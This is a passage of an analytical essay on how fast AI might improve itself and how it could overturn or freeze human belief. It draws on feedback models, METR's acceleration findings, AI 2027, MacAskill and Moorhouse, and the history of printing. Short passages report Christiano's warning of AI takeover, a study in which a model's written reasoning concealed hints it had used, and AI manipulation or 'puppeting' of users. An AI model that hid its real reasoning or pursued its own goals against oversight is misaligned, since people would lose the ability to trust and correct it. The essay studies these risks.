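A separate AI Impacts analysis, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, judged a large jump in any particular technology quite unlikely. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the range of human abilities.) It found the arguments that AGI would be an exception unconvincing, though "not decisively so". This moderately supports Christiano's side. But the most important argument for an exception is that AGI could help improve itself, and few of the technologies in the survey could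 do that, so this argument needs a different kind of test.

### The feedback model

Economists who study self-improving AI have reduced much of the question to one number, *r*. Each time the total research ever done on AI software doubles, the quality of the software doubles *r* times. Quality here means how much AI work a fixed set of chips can do, so doubling the quality would let a company run twice as many equally able AI researchers on the same chips.

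As discoveries get harder, each doubling of quality takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. If AI does all the research, each doubling also makes research go twice as fast. Each doubling time is therefore 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times the last. If the first doubling takes a year, the results are:

| *r* | Each doubling time compared with the last | Tenth doubling takes | First ten doublings take | All doublings end after |
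|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 14.5 years | 53 years | never |
| 1 | the same | 1 year | 10 years | never |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 4 months | 6.3 years | 9.2 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 16 days | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |

When *r* is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, but as with the population equation, it would hit some real-world limit before the formula reached infinity. When *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and when *r* is below 1, growth keeps slowing down.

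Even a loop that slows down could bring a large burst of progress at the start. Suppose that *r* is 0.7 and that handing all the research to AI initially makes software improve eight times as fast as before. The pace would return to its old level after seven doublings, when software would be 128 times better. At the old pace, the same period would have brought only about two and a half doublings.

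Published estimates of *r* lie on both sides of 1. In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated it at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic problem. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* holds computing power constant and uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. It concludes that full automation of AI research would probably fit more than three years of progress into one year, and gives about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten years of progress.

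At 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last, so a fairly small overestimate could mean that progress would slow down rather than explode. One likely source of error is that the numbers of researchers and computers grew together in the past, so the data do not show clearly how much each contributed. If half the benefit came from having more computers for experiments, and a company's stock of computers then stopped growing, the threshold for acceleration would rise from 1 to 2.

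Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, consider both this problem and the months it takes to train a new system from scratch. They think companies might get around both, for example by improving existing models instead of starting again. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds the data weak and the models badly specified. It concludes that the evidence for increasing returns is suggestive but very uncertain, and that researchers should run experiments to measure them. The call for experiments seems right, since a company could learn a lot by giving matched research teams different amounts of computing power.

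### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that supporters of an intelligence explosion have not justified their assumptions about growth. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes the claim that it will then keep accelerating until it is hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence.

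Thorstad's objection with the most data behind it is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved over 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems rather than the people working on them.

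The feedback model already allows for this, however. Chips doubled about 21 times over those 43 years, so an eighteenfold rise in research means that each doubling took about 15% more research than the last. That gives an *r* of about 5, well above the threshold. If every doubling of chip density had also doubled the output of chip engineers, progress would have sped up greatly despite the falling returns. This didn't happen, because engineers did most of the work themselves. Falling returns can stop an explosion only if they fall faster than the AI researchers improve.

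Thorstad also argues that one bottleneck is enough to slow the whole process. If nine-tenths of a procedure becomes instantaneous and the rest cannot go any faster, the procedure runs only ten times as fast. New chip factories, power stations and mines take time to build. This is a good argument against a takeoff in hours, but a weaker one against a takeoff in a few years, since a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of research into a year.

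Thorstad also objects that enormous growth in computing power has produced only steady gains in performance. From 1972 to 2022 the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 to 114 billion, and he doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research on chess, Go, weather forecasting and other tasks, in which exponential increases in computing power brought at best linear gains. But when a chess program's rating climbs steadily, its odds of beating an unchanged opponent grow exponentially. A lead of 400 rating points means odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 means about a hundred to one.

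Thorstad has a better answer to Chalmers's defence of the assumption that design ability keeps pace with intelligence. Chalmers argued that Alan Turing was only modestly more intelligent than an average person, yet he could design a computer while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this example comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. One early example can't show that gains in intelligence would keep producing large gains in design ability through many rounds of self-improvement.

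Thorstad argues that supporters of an intelligence explosion have the burden of proof; he does not claim to have shown that one is impossible. He challenged them to name a plausible measure of intelligence that had grown exponentially. A year later METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, offered a candidate. It measured how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that AI could complete half the time, and found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

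### *AI 2027* and "normal technology"

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-writers published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about a fictional company whose AI takes over its research. The story puts checkable dates on the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. In early 2026 the company's algorithms improve one and a half times as fast as they would without AI. By March 2027 they improve about four times as fast, and by September the AI makes a year's worth of such progress every week. Superintelligence follows within months.

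Altman gave a calmer version two months later in his essay "The Gentle Singularity". He wrote that "the takeoff has started", but that people would experience it as a smooth curve and quickly take each new wonder for granted. He called AI's help with AI research a "larval version" of self-improvement. He expected systems that could find new insights to arrive in 2026, and robots that could do useful work in the real world to arrive in 2027. AI's contributions to mathematics have borne out the 2026 prediction.

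The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in the same month as *AI 2027*. They count even technologies as important as electricity and the internet as "normal". They argue that AI is a tool whose effects depend on how quickly people and organisations learn to use it, which takes decades in high-stakes work. Their best precedent is the electric motor. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly forty years, until they redesigned buildings and jobs that had been laid out around a single steam engine.

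By November 2026 Christiano, who had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, was more alarmed than most of the people he had once argued against. In lectures in Toronto, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", in which AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and nobody could stop them. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. In an interview a few days later (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026), he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies do not slow down.

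This is hard to reconcile with the slow takeoff he predicted in 2018. To meet his old definition, world output would have to grow by 19% a year for four years, and superintelligence in 2027 would leave no time for that unless the economy took years to respond. One reason for his new view is the surge of AI results in mathematics in October 2026, which he thought surpassed the previous decade. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he asked what would happen if the same thing occurred in machine learning, which he considers similar to mathematics but messier and more dependent on computing power.

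In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) tried to separate two questions that people often treat as one: whether to take AI's power seriously, and whether to take the obstacles to its use seriously. They think many heads of AI companies take only the power seriously and assume that a superintelligence would overcome every obstacle. They find it surprising that some of the industry's strongest critics share this view. Others treat existing professions and rules as fixed and expect technology to fit around them.

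Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote "AI as Normal Technology," think that if AI designs a new drug in a week, clinical trials will still take years, but governments could then ask whether parts of the trials can safely go faster. They also expect AI to keep improving quickly and want to measure how close it is to automating its own research. This concession to the other side leaves their disagreement with "AI 2027" about technology much narrower than the two titles suggest.

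### The evidence to December 2026

The sharpest rise in test scores came in mathematics. When the research group Epoch AI introduced Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems, in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version. People who expect a sudden takeoff can fairly cite this rise, which took little more than a year.

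But a fixed test can make steady progress look like a jump. If an AI starts at 5% and its odds of solving a typical problem double every six weeks, it would score about 63% after seven months and 98% after fourteen, without any change in its rate of improvement. The scores do show that improvement was very fast.

Relatively few businesses have changed because of AI. US Census Bureau figures reported in December 2026 show that about a quarter of American businesses use it. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of companies reported any effect from AI on their operating profit, a share that had stopped rising. Neither survey measures how much AI can do. The Census Bureau counts a firm as a user whether it has automated half its work or only uses AI to draft some letters.

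Narayanan and Kapoor see the gap between these figures and the mathematics scores as typical of a normal technology in its early years. Christiano and others who fear a fast takeoff can accept the same figures, because the feedback loop runs inside a few AI companies and does not depend on adoption by dentists or insurers. On their view, business surveys would show little uptake until shortly before AI transformed society. The argument is reasonable, but it means that slow uptake could never count against their view, so they need evidence from inside the AI companies.

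In November, METR reported the results of eleven weeks spent examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen of its employees. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the speedup, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

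The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of the assessment on trust.

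Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the overall pace of progress implies a much larger speedup in researchers' work. Suppose that better software and more computing power each used to add one doubling of capability a year. If the total rises from two doublings to four and computing power still adds one, software must add three. Finding better software takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these count equally and only the researchers' work speeds up, that work must become nine times as fast, the square of three.

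Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, gives a range of four to nine. She raises it to about ten because the easiest discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff had informally reported a speed-up of about twelve. She writes that if this compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the squaring makes her result very sensitive to METR's estimate. With a starting value of 1.4 instead of 2, the same steps give a speed-up of about three.

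Comparisons with *AI 2027* reach opposite conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's finding as several months ahead of the scenario. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses figures from OpenAI and Google for the length of tasks their AI systems can complete in real work with an 80% success rate. Compared with those figures, the scenario's figure is more than 110 times too high for both companies, and estimates based on METR's benchmark tasks are 33 and 41 times too high.

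Both comparisons could be accurate. AI might double the pace of research by doing thousands of short tasks very well while people handle the long and messy ones. Kapoor and colleagues see such a gap widening between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI systems carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers "unambiguously". METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that performance on easily checked tasks is also getting harder to measure.

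The dispute therefore depends largely on what kind of work AI research is. A company can easily check whether a new training method improves scores by running it. Choosing which methods to try, and noticing that a test no longer measures anything useful, is much more like open-ended science. If the checkable part is most of the job, Christiano's comparison with mathematics is a good one and a very fast takeoff is a serious possibility. If not, people will remain the bottleneck Thorstad describes, at least until AI improves at the open-ended part.

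Another year of acceleration at Anthropic would not show whether *r* is above or below 1. The company is still handing more of its research over to AI, and that alone would raise the pace for a while even if *r* were below 1. The answer would become clear only after AI was doing nearly all the work, when doubling times would begin to shrink if *r* were above 1 or lengthen if it were below 1.

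## How AI might overturn belief: arguments since 2018

Models of takeoff deal with how fast AI might improve but not how it might affect belief. Since 2018, several writers have tried to explain how AI could overturn people's beliefs. Some expect beliefs to change within a few years, and others expect them to drift over decades. Some also fear that AI could stop beliefs from changing at all.

### Answers without reasons

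Henry Kissinger, the former American Secretary of State, argued in *How the Enlightenment Ends* (2018) that machines that teach themselves could end the age that began when reason replaced faith as the main way of understanding the world. He had heard a conference speaker describe a program that was learning the board game Go by playing against itself. A program called AlphaGo went on to beat the world's best players.

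Kissinger argued that every civilisation has had its own way of explaining things: religion in the Middle Ages, reason in the Enlightenment, history in the nineteenth century and ideology in the twentieth. A machine that trains itself reaches its results through a vast number of small numerical adjustments, and it may be unable to produce an explanation of why a result is right. If its results are better than ours, people will probably follow them anyway. Kissinger asked what would become of human consciousness once societies could no longer interpret their world "in terms that are meaningful to them". He did not answer the question or say when this might happen.

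Kissinger also worried that imitating AI would change how people think. Go players had traditionally studied the game partly for lessons about life, whereas AlphaGo's training rewarded only winning. He wondered whether people could learn the program's strange new moves, and they did. A 2023 study by Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021, and found that the quality of play had barely changed for decades before rising clearly after superhuman programs appeared. But Go is a favourable case for learning from AI, because a player can test a borrowed move by playing it.

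People also relied on answers they could not explain long before AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. They had good reason to trust it because they could see that it relieved pain. Kissinger's fear is more serious for questions whose answers cannot be tested this way. He mentions children learning values from machines and people asking machines about the meaning of life.

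Today's chatbots, unlike AlphaGo, offer reasons for almost anything they say, but those reasons may have little to do with how the system reached its answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints in test questions and found that when the company's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. People who keep the Enlightenment habit of asking for reasons could therefore still be misled by the reasons they get.

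Kissinger developed the argument with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. In a 2019 article, quoted in the blog post *the synthesizers in charge* (2019), they called the shift from medieval to modern thought the closest historical parallel. The political scientist Nye (2021) summarizes their 2021 book as a warning that AI will challenge "the primacy of human reason". According to *The New Human-Machine World* (Berkowitz, 2023), they wrote after ChatGPT appeared that it could transform human thinking more than anything since the invention of printing.

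Printing is a poor precedent for sudden change. Gutenberg printed his Bible around 1455, about three centuries before the best-known works of the French Enlightenment, and Kissinger himself says that the Age of Reason replaced the Age of Religion gradually. The press also helped religion first. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) points out that printing spread the polemics of the Reformation to a mass public.

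A scornful reply to Kissinger in Boing Boing (2018) argued that he had mistaken "a metaphor about corporate dominance for a prediction about machine dominance". It said that the real threat comes from giant companies, and that policies Kissinger supported had helped to create them. Who owns the machines matters, but breaking up the companies would not make a neural network's answers easier to explain.

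In a more philosophical reply, *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?*, Hui (2019) denies that the Enlightenment is over. He sees it as both a philosophical and a political movement, which European powers spread around the world along with their ships, weapons and idea of progress. He argues that faster technology continues this process by drawing every society onto the timeline of Western modernity. He wants societies to develop technology in different directions, each drawing on its own traditions.

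Hui and Kissinger are partly talking about different things. A country could quickly adopt Western machines, as Hui describes, while its citizens gradually stopped asking how the machines produced their answers, as Kissinger feared.

### A century of ideas in ten years

The philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse are more concerned with the speed of change. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they ask readers to imagine that everything people discovered, invented and came to believe between 1925 and 2025 had arrived in the ten years after 1925. Their list of ideas includes universal human rights, later feminism, decolonisation, animal rights, environmentalism, fascism, Maoism, neoliberalism, existentialism and postmodernism.

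At ten times the pace, each year of real history takes about five weeks. Some events would then fall as follows:

| Event | Real date | Date at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| First atomic test | July 1945 | January 1927 |
| Universal Declaration of Human Rights | December 1948 | May 1927 |
| Cuban Missile Crisis | October 1962 | October 1928 |
| Betty Friedan's *The Feminine Mystique* | February 1963 | October 1928 |
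| First moon landing | July 1969 | June 1929 |
| End of the Soviet Union | December 1991 | September 1931 |

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the Cuban Missile Crisis to show how such a pace would affect decisions. At ten times the pace, the thirteen-day crisis would have lasted about 31 hours. President Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles on the morning of 16 October and announced a naval blockade on the evening of 22 October. Several of his advisers at first favoured bombing the missile sites, and at the faster pace they would have had about 15 hours to change their minds. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

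If technology and human thought both sped up tenfold, nobody would notice any difference. The danger comes from technology speeding up while people do not, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call asymmetric acceleration. They compare it to living through the past century at its normal pace but being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Kennedy would still have had thirteen days to resolve the Cuban missile crisis, but less than 22 waking hours to think.

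The example shows why haste is dangerous, but faster invention would not necessarily make a crisis shorter. In 1962 the pace depended on how fast ships could sail, how quickly Soviet crews could finish the missile sites, and how long diplomatic messages took to send and translate. To shorten a crisis, new technology would have to speed up steps like these directly, as missiles sped up attacks when they replaced bombers.

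In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, MacAskill suggested that AI might bring as much as a thousand years of progress in a decade. He imagined a medieval king who has to replace his bows and arrows with atomic weapons to meet an ideological threat from a country he has never heard of. About two months earlier, the king learned that his god does not exist and that he is descended from monkeys, and he is still coming to terms with this.

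The military threat to the king is more plausible than the religious one. An atomic bomb kills people whether or not they accept the physics behind it, but people can hear about evolution and still believe in God. In a 2024 Gallup poll, 165 years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, only 24% of Americans said that humans had evolved without God playing any part. Another 34% said that God had guided the process, and 37% said that God had created people in their present form. A medieval king would have had priests to help him either reconcile evolution with his faith or reject it.

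### The growth figures

The case for "a century in a decade" depends on how fast research effort grows. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The computing power available for running AI systems grows about 2.5-fold a year, and each unit of it can do about ten times as much AI work of the same quality as it could a year earlier. Together these multiply AI research effort by 25 a year, which is growth of 2,400%, or 600 times the human rate.

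A century of progress in a decade would take more than ten times as many researchers, because discoveries become harder to make. Research effort growing at 4% a year would increase about 50-fold over a century. Making the same discoveries in a tenth of the time would take ten times the effort at every stage, so effort would end at about 500 times its starting level. MacAskill and Moorhouse's fuller model, which also allows for lower returns when many researchers work at once, gives a figure of 600.

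They think AI could easily exceed this. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort first equals that of all human researchers, then grows fivefold a year for a decade, for a total increase of about ten million-fold. (A later passage inconsistently gives the low estimate as ten billion-fold.) They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, but the conservative scenario still exceeds it by a factor of about a thousand.

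The allowance for experiments is the least secure number in the calculation, because they chose a factor of ten without deriving it. If a field must wait years for a clinical trial, extra thinking may hardly help. They answer that mathematics, computer science and simulation could advance quickly enough to produce a century's worth of progress even if medicine stood still. Progress of that kind might do little to unsettle old beliefs, since theorems have rarely troubled a church as much as Darwin or Galileo did.

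### Whether ideologies would keep pace

Research effort may explain how soon people get penicillin or the transistor, but it has much less to do with decolonisation, which depended on wars, mass movements and the bankruptcy of empires. By including political movements in the list, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that these would speed up along with technology. But they also assume that people would think no faster, and movements consist largely of people thinking, arguing and organising. If people would think no faster, much of the list would take longer than ten years.

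Generations also take time to replace one another. If adult life lasts about sixty years, roughly one adult in sixty is replaced each year, or 17% in a decade. A conviction that spreads only as the young replace the old would take thirty years to reach half of all adults, no matter how many inventions appeared.

Adults can also change their minds, sometimes very quickly. Benito Mussolini founded his Fascist movement in March 1919 and was prime minister of Italy by the end of October 1922. Italy had no tenfold speedup in technology in those years, but it had just come through a terrible war and faced strikes, inflation and political violence. This suggests that AI would speed up ideological change mainly by causing similar crises, so belief would change because society had broken down.

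AI could also affect ideologies more directly. MacAskill and Moorhouse fear "viral ideologies", sets of ideas that spread widely despite being false or harmful. They mention the belief in witches, which led to tens of thousands of executions in early modern Europe. Some of these ideologies include ways to explain away any evidence against them. People could use AI to search for ideas with these properties, as advertisers already search for effective slogans.

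However, AI can produce new ideas far more easily than it can increase people's attention. If a program writes a thousand new philosophies in an afternoon, they all compete for the same limited hours of reading. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect that people who know how well machines argue might become more stubborn and distrust good arguments along with bad ones. They suggest the biggest risk may be that society ignores important new truths. Their paper therefore gives some support to both the forecast that beliefs will change too fast and the forecast that they will hardly change at all.

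### Culture by and for machines

In *Position*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control of their civilisation through "gradual disempowerment", without any jump in AI's abilities. The economy, the state and culture have all depended on human work and thought, which gives people influence over them even where nobody planned it. As AI replaces people in each, that influence weakens.

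In culture, people might at first use AI to help write songs, news and sermons. Later, AI might produce most of them, choose which ones each person sees and discuss them with that person. Eventually AI systems might also become a large part of the audience, as they read and summarise one another's work. An idea could then spread because machines reproduce it well, even if few people have any use for it.

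Until now, every idea has needed people to keep it alive, which has limited how harmful a lasting creed can be. The Shakers, a Christian sect, required celibacy and so could grow only by attracting converts or adopting children. They had several thousand members in the 1840s and have only a handful today. If software could preserve and preach such a creed, it could last even if its believers had no children or died out.

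Belief could change profoundly in this way without anything people would call an event. Suppose 10% of people hold a new outlook, and each year of constant exposure to machine-made culture raises a typical person's odds of holding it by 5%. After fifty years 56% would hold it, yet the share would never have risen by much more than one percentage point in a single year. A poll with a three-point margin of error could easily miss each year's rise.

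This would overturn belief without a sudden technological advance or social collapse. The theory is also hard to test early on, because ordinary cultural change looks much the same. Beliefs drifted before AI existed, and people who dislike the direction can always blame the newest technology.

Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat people as far too passive. He argues that the feedback loops they describe all make the problem worse, and that they leave out strikes, protest movements, new laws and simple refusal. He cites the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who struck in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. He draws on psychological research into reactance, the urge to recover a freedom that someone seems to be taking away. He expects different results in America, Europe and China because their institutions differ. In some countries, "AI-loyalists"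 whose living depends on the technology might face a movement of "anti-AI radicals".

He is right that a forecast of several decades should include resistance, but his examples are not very reassuring. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived, and the mills went on mechanising. Machine-made culture may be harder to resist than a power loom, because people choose it a little at a time and often enjoy it. Unlike a weaver who knew what had taken his job, someone whose opinions have shifted over twenty years of pleasant conversations with AI may not know that there is anything to resist.

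Jedlička also proposes that an abrupt break could come in society before it comes in technology. He calls this a "social singularity", a point at which the expectation of superhuman AI provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect the technology. As in a bank run, expectations would change the outcome, but here they might prevent the expected event, a technological singularity, rather than cause it. He does not say how anyone could recognise the threshold in advance. A ban on superintelligence like the one before Congress would presumably count if it became law and governments enforced it, but not while it remained a bill.

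### Invented religions and the loss of purpose

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) is mostly about rogue AI, terrorism, dictatorship and unemployment. A shorter part covers what might go wrong even if the world avoids all of those. AI could "invent some new religion and convert millions of people to it". Most people might become addicted to talking with AI. Others might be "puppeted" by a system that watches everything they do and tells them what to say and do, so that they live successful lives without freedom or pride in what they achieve. Ordinary business incentives could produce any of these outcomes, with everyone involved nominally agreeing.

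Amodei offers these as examples of what to watch for and gives no probabilities. AI would remove one limit on religious conversion, the supply of missionaries. In 2024 the Mormon church had about 74,000 full-time missionaries and gained about 309,000 converts, or roughly four per missionary. A chatbot that talked with 100 million people would gain a million converts if it persuaded one in a hundred.

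But people rarely join a religion because a stranger's argument persuaded them. In the 1960s the sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark followed an early American branch of the Unification Church and found that people usually joined after forming close ties with members. An AI companion might therefore convert more people than an AI preacher. Jedlička reports a 2026 study in which Nozawa and colleagues placed small robots in homes with children. The robots could not speak, yet the children bonded with them within days and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. The study doesn't show that the children's beliefs changed, but it suggests that people can form the necessary ties with machines.

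Amodei proposes training AI systems to serve their users' long-term interests in a way that thoughtful people would approve of, and he mentions the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. Such training might well prevent addiction and manipulation. But it would also give the company a large say in what millions of people hear about the good life, so it does not remove the influence over belief that worries him.

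He is more hopeful about purpose. He argues it does not depend on being the best in the world at something, and that people can find it for very long periods in stories and projects they love. They would need to stop measuring their worth by the economic value they produce, a change he says society has to make but admits it might handle badly.

Chess supports the first part of his argument. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and Chess.com now has more than 200 million registered members, almost none of whom expected to be the best. However, people may miss being needed more than being the best. In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only factory had closed. The villagers had much more free time, but borrowing from the library fell by nearly half between 1929 and 1931, even though the library had stopped charging.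 They were also very poor, so the study can't show how people with plenty of money would respond to having no work.

Amodei thinks AI could disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, but people have tied their self-respect to work for generations. If that attitude took even twenty years to change, many people would judge themselves by a standard they could no longer meet, and might be miserable as a result.

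He also argues that citizens in a democracy have power partly because the economy cannot run without them. If it could, he writes, the "implicit social contract of democracy may stop working". Ian Morris's theory of values implies something similar, since it attributes modern equality to what industrial economies require of people. Still, many democracies have given the vote to pensioners and the severely disabled regardless of what they produce, so citizens can support political equality for other reasons.

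### Freezing one ideology in place

Some of the same writers also fear that AI could stop beliefs from changing. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this value lock-in, in which a group makes its views last for an extremely long time, perhaps permanently.

Dictatorships have usually ended because soldiers refused orders, officials changed sides, a leader died and the successor had different aims, or a foreign power intervened. AI could weaken each of these causes. Automated police and soldiers would not desert. Surveillance and reliable lie detection could find dissenters before they organised. A regime could copy an AI's values exactly from one generation of machines to the next, and a world government would have no foreign rivals. A regime with a 5% chance of falling each year lasts 20 years on average, and if these tools cut the chance to 0.1%, that average would rise to 1,000 years.

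Some methods would act directly on people's convictions. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a believer who uses future brain technology to make it much harder to lose his faith, and then does the same to his children. Governments could also sign treaties that machines would enforce indefinitely, even after both sides regretted them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare permanent AI values to scriptures and constitutions, which have helped institutions last for centuries because scribes and printers could copy them unchanged. But people can reinterpret an unchanged text. In 1896 the American Supreme Court held that the constitutional guarantee of equal protection allowed racial segregation in railway carriages, and in 1954 it held that the same words forbade segregation in public schools. AI could make values more lasting than any scripture could, because a regime could preserve the interpreter as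 well as the text, and so keep the same interpretation in force.

Even a preserved interpreter would meet cases nobody had foreseen, and might extend the old values in ways the people who chose them would have hated. Lock-in also requires developers to give an AI exactly the values they intend and keep those values from changing, which nobody can yet do reliably. A regime that tried too early might create machines that pursued other goals.

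A milder form could arise without a dictator. Jedlička describes how early technical choices can become hard to reverse, as Britain's choice of a standard railway gauge did after 1846. He expects early decisions about training data and rules to leave lasting traces in later AI systems, which he calls "foundational imprints". Some Chinese models already refuse politically sensitive questions, and Elon Musk has promoted his company's chatbot Grok as "anti-woke". If hundreds of millions of people put their questions to a few such systems, the opinions that developers build into them in the 2020s could outlast the circumstances that made those opinions seem sensible. But Jedlička's examples suggest several rival orthodoxies, since Chinese systems differ from American ones, and American systems differ from one another.

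## Evidence on how fast technology changes belief

Most of these forecasts concern machines that nobody has built, but economists and psychologists have measured how some existing technologies, from the printing press to the chatbot, affected belief. The history of the press shows how long one large change of belief took and what it required besides a new machine, though it is a poor guide to what a superintelligence would do.

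### Printing and the Reformation

Martin Luther called the printing press God's "highest and ultimate gift of grace". The historians Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin thought it "ridiculous" to call the Reformation the child of the press. Comparing cities with and without presses does not settle whether the press caused the Reformation, because printers chose where to work. They preferred large towns with universities and bishops, where they could sell the most books, and the Church was one of their best customers. In the raw figures, cities that had a press by 1500 were less likely than others to become Protestant.

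Rubin (2014), in *Printing and Protestants*, addressed this problem by using each city's distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg built his press. Most early printers had been Gutenberg's apprentices or partners, and they kept the recipe for the metal type secret, so printing spread outward from Mainz. Towns near Mainz were therefore more likely to get a press, for a reason Rubin argued was unrelated to their religious leanings. Economists call such a variable an instrument. Rubin used only the differences in printing that distance could predict, which separates the effect of a press from that of, for example, an unusually literate population.

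He found that a press by 1500 made a city at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. An earlier version, Rubin (2012), gives estimates for three dates:

| Year | Effect of a press, adjusting for city size, location and so on | Effect of a press, using distance from Mainz |
|---|---|---|
| 1530 | No clear effect | 52.1 points |
| 1560 | 9.4 points | 43.6 points |
| 1600 | 11.0 points | 28.7 points |

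The two methods give very different numbers, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Rubin argues that the Church brought presses to the towns where it was strongest, which hides much of the effect in the middle column. That is plausible, but the estimates also depend on the statistical technique. When he tried another standard technique in the earlier version, the results were weaker and the effect in 1600 disappeared. He also found that distance from Mainz did not predict which towns had bishops or grew quickly, though no check can rule out every other link.

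In *New media and competition*, Dittmar and Seabold classified religious works as Protestant or Catholic by the wording of their titles, and found that competition among printers predicted what they printed. Cities with several printers may have differed in other ways, so Dittmar and Seabold used printers' deaths as an instrument for competition. A death came at a more or less random time, and it often broke up a local cartel and let new firms in.

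Their 2017 draft, *New Media and Market Structure*, covers 191 German-speaking cities. Each extra printer working in a city in the decade before Luther's protest raised by 18 percentage points the chance that the city would later produce at least 50 Protestant publications. By the same method, each extra printer also increased the number of Catholic publications, by a little under half as much as the number of Protestant ones. Competition among printers seems to have produced more religious argument on both sides and to have benefited the Protestant newcomers more.

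The delay between the printing press and the Reformation matters most for predictions of a sudden break. Luther circulated his theses in 1517, some sixty years after Gutenberg printed his Bible. By 1500, printers had already produced nearly eight million books, most of them religious works in Latin. In an article for the London School of Economics, Dittmar and Seabold report that book prices fell by 2.4% a year for more than a century. At that rate, a book in 1517 would have cost about a fifth of its 1450 price.

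Events moved much faster after 1517. Luther's publications sold more than 300,000 copies in three years. Cities began to pass laws reforming worship, schools and poor relief in the 1520s, and about a third of the German-speaking cities in Rubin's data were Protestant by 1530. The wave of new laws ended in the 1540s, when war broke out. Book prices had fallen steadily for sixty years, and official religion then changed within a single generation.

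However, a change in official religion did not necessarily change what people believed. The historian Gerald Strauss read Lutheran church inspectors' reports from later in the century and found complaints that many villagers barely knew the catechism. The change was also narrower than the overturning of belief that Adams or Kurzweil imagined, since Protestants and Catholics fought over how God saves people but both believed that he does.

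### Robots and religious decline

Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, tested whether robots and AI weaken religion. People often pray for practical help, such as recovery from an illness. If machines seem able to do what once took a miracle, the argument runs, people will rely on religion less. Jackson and colleagues tested this in five studies:

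| Setting | Data | Finding |
|---|---|---|
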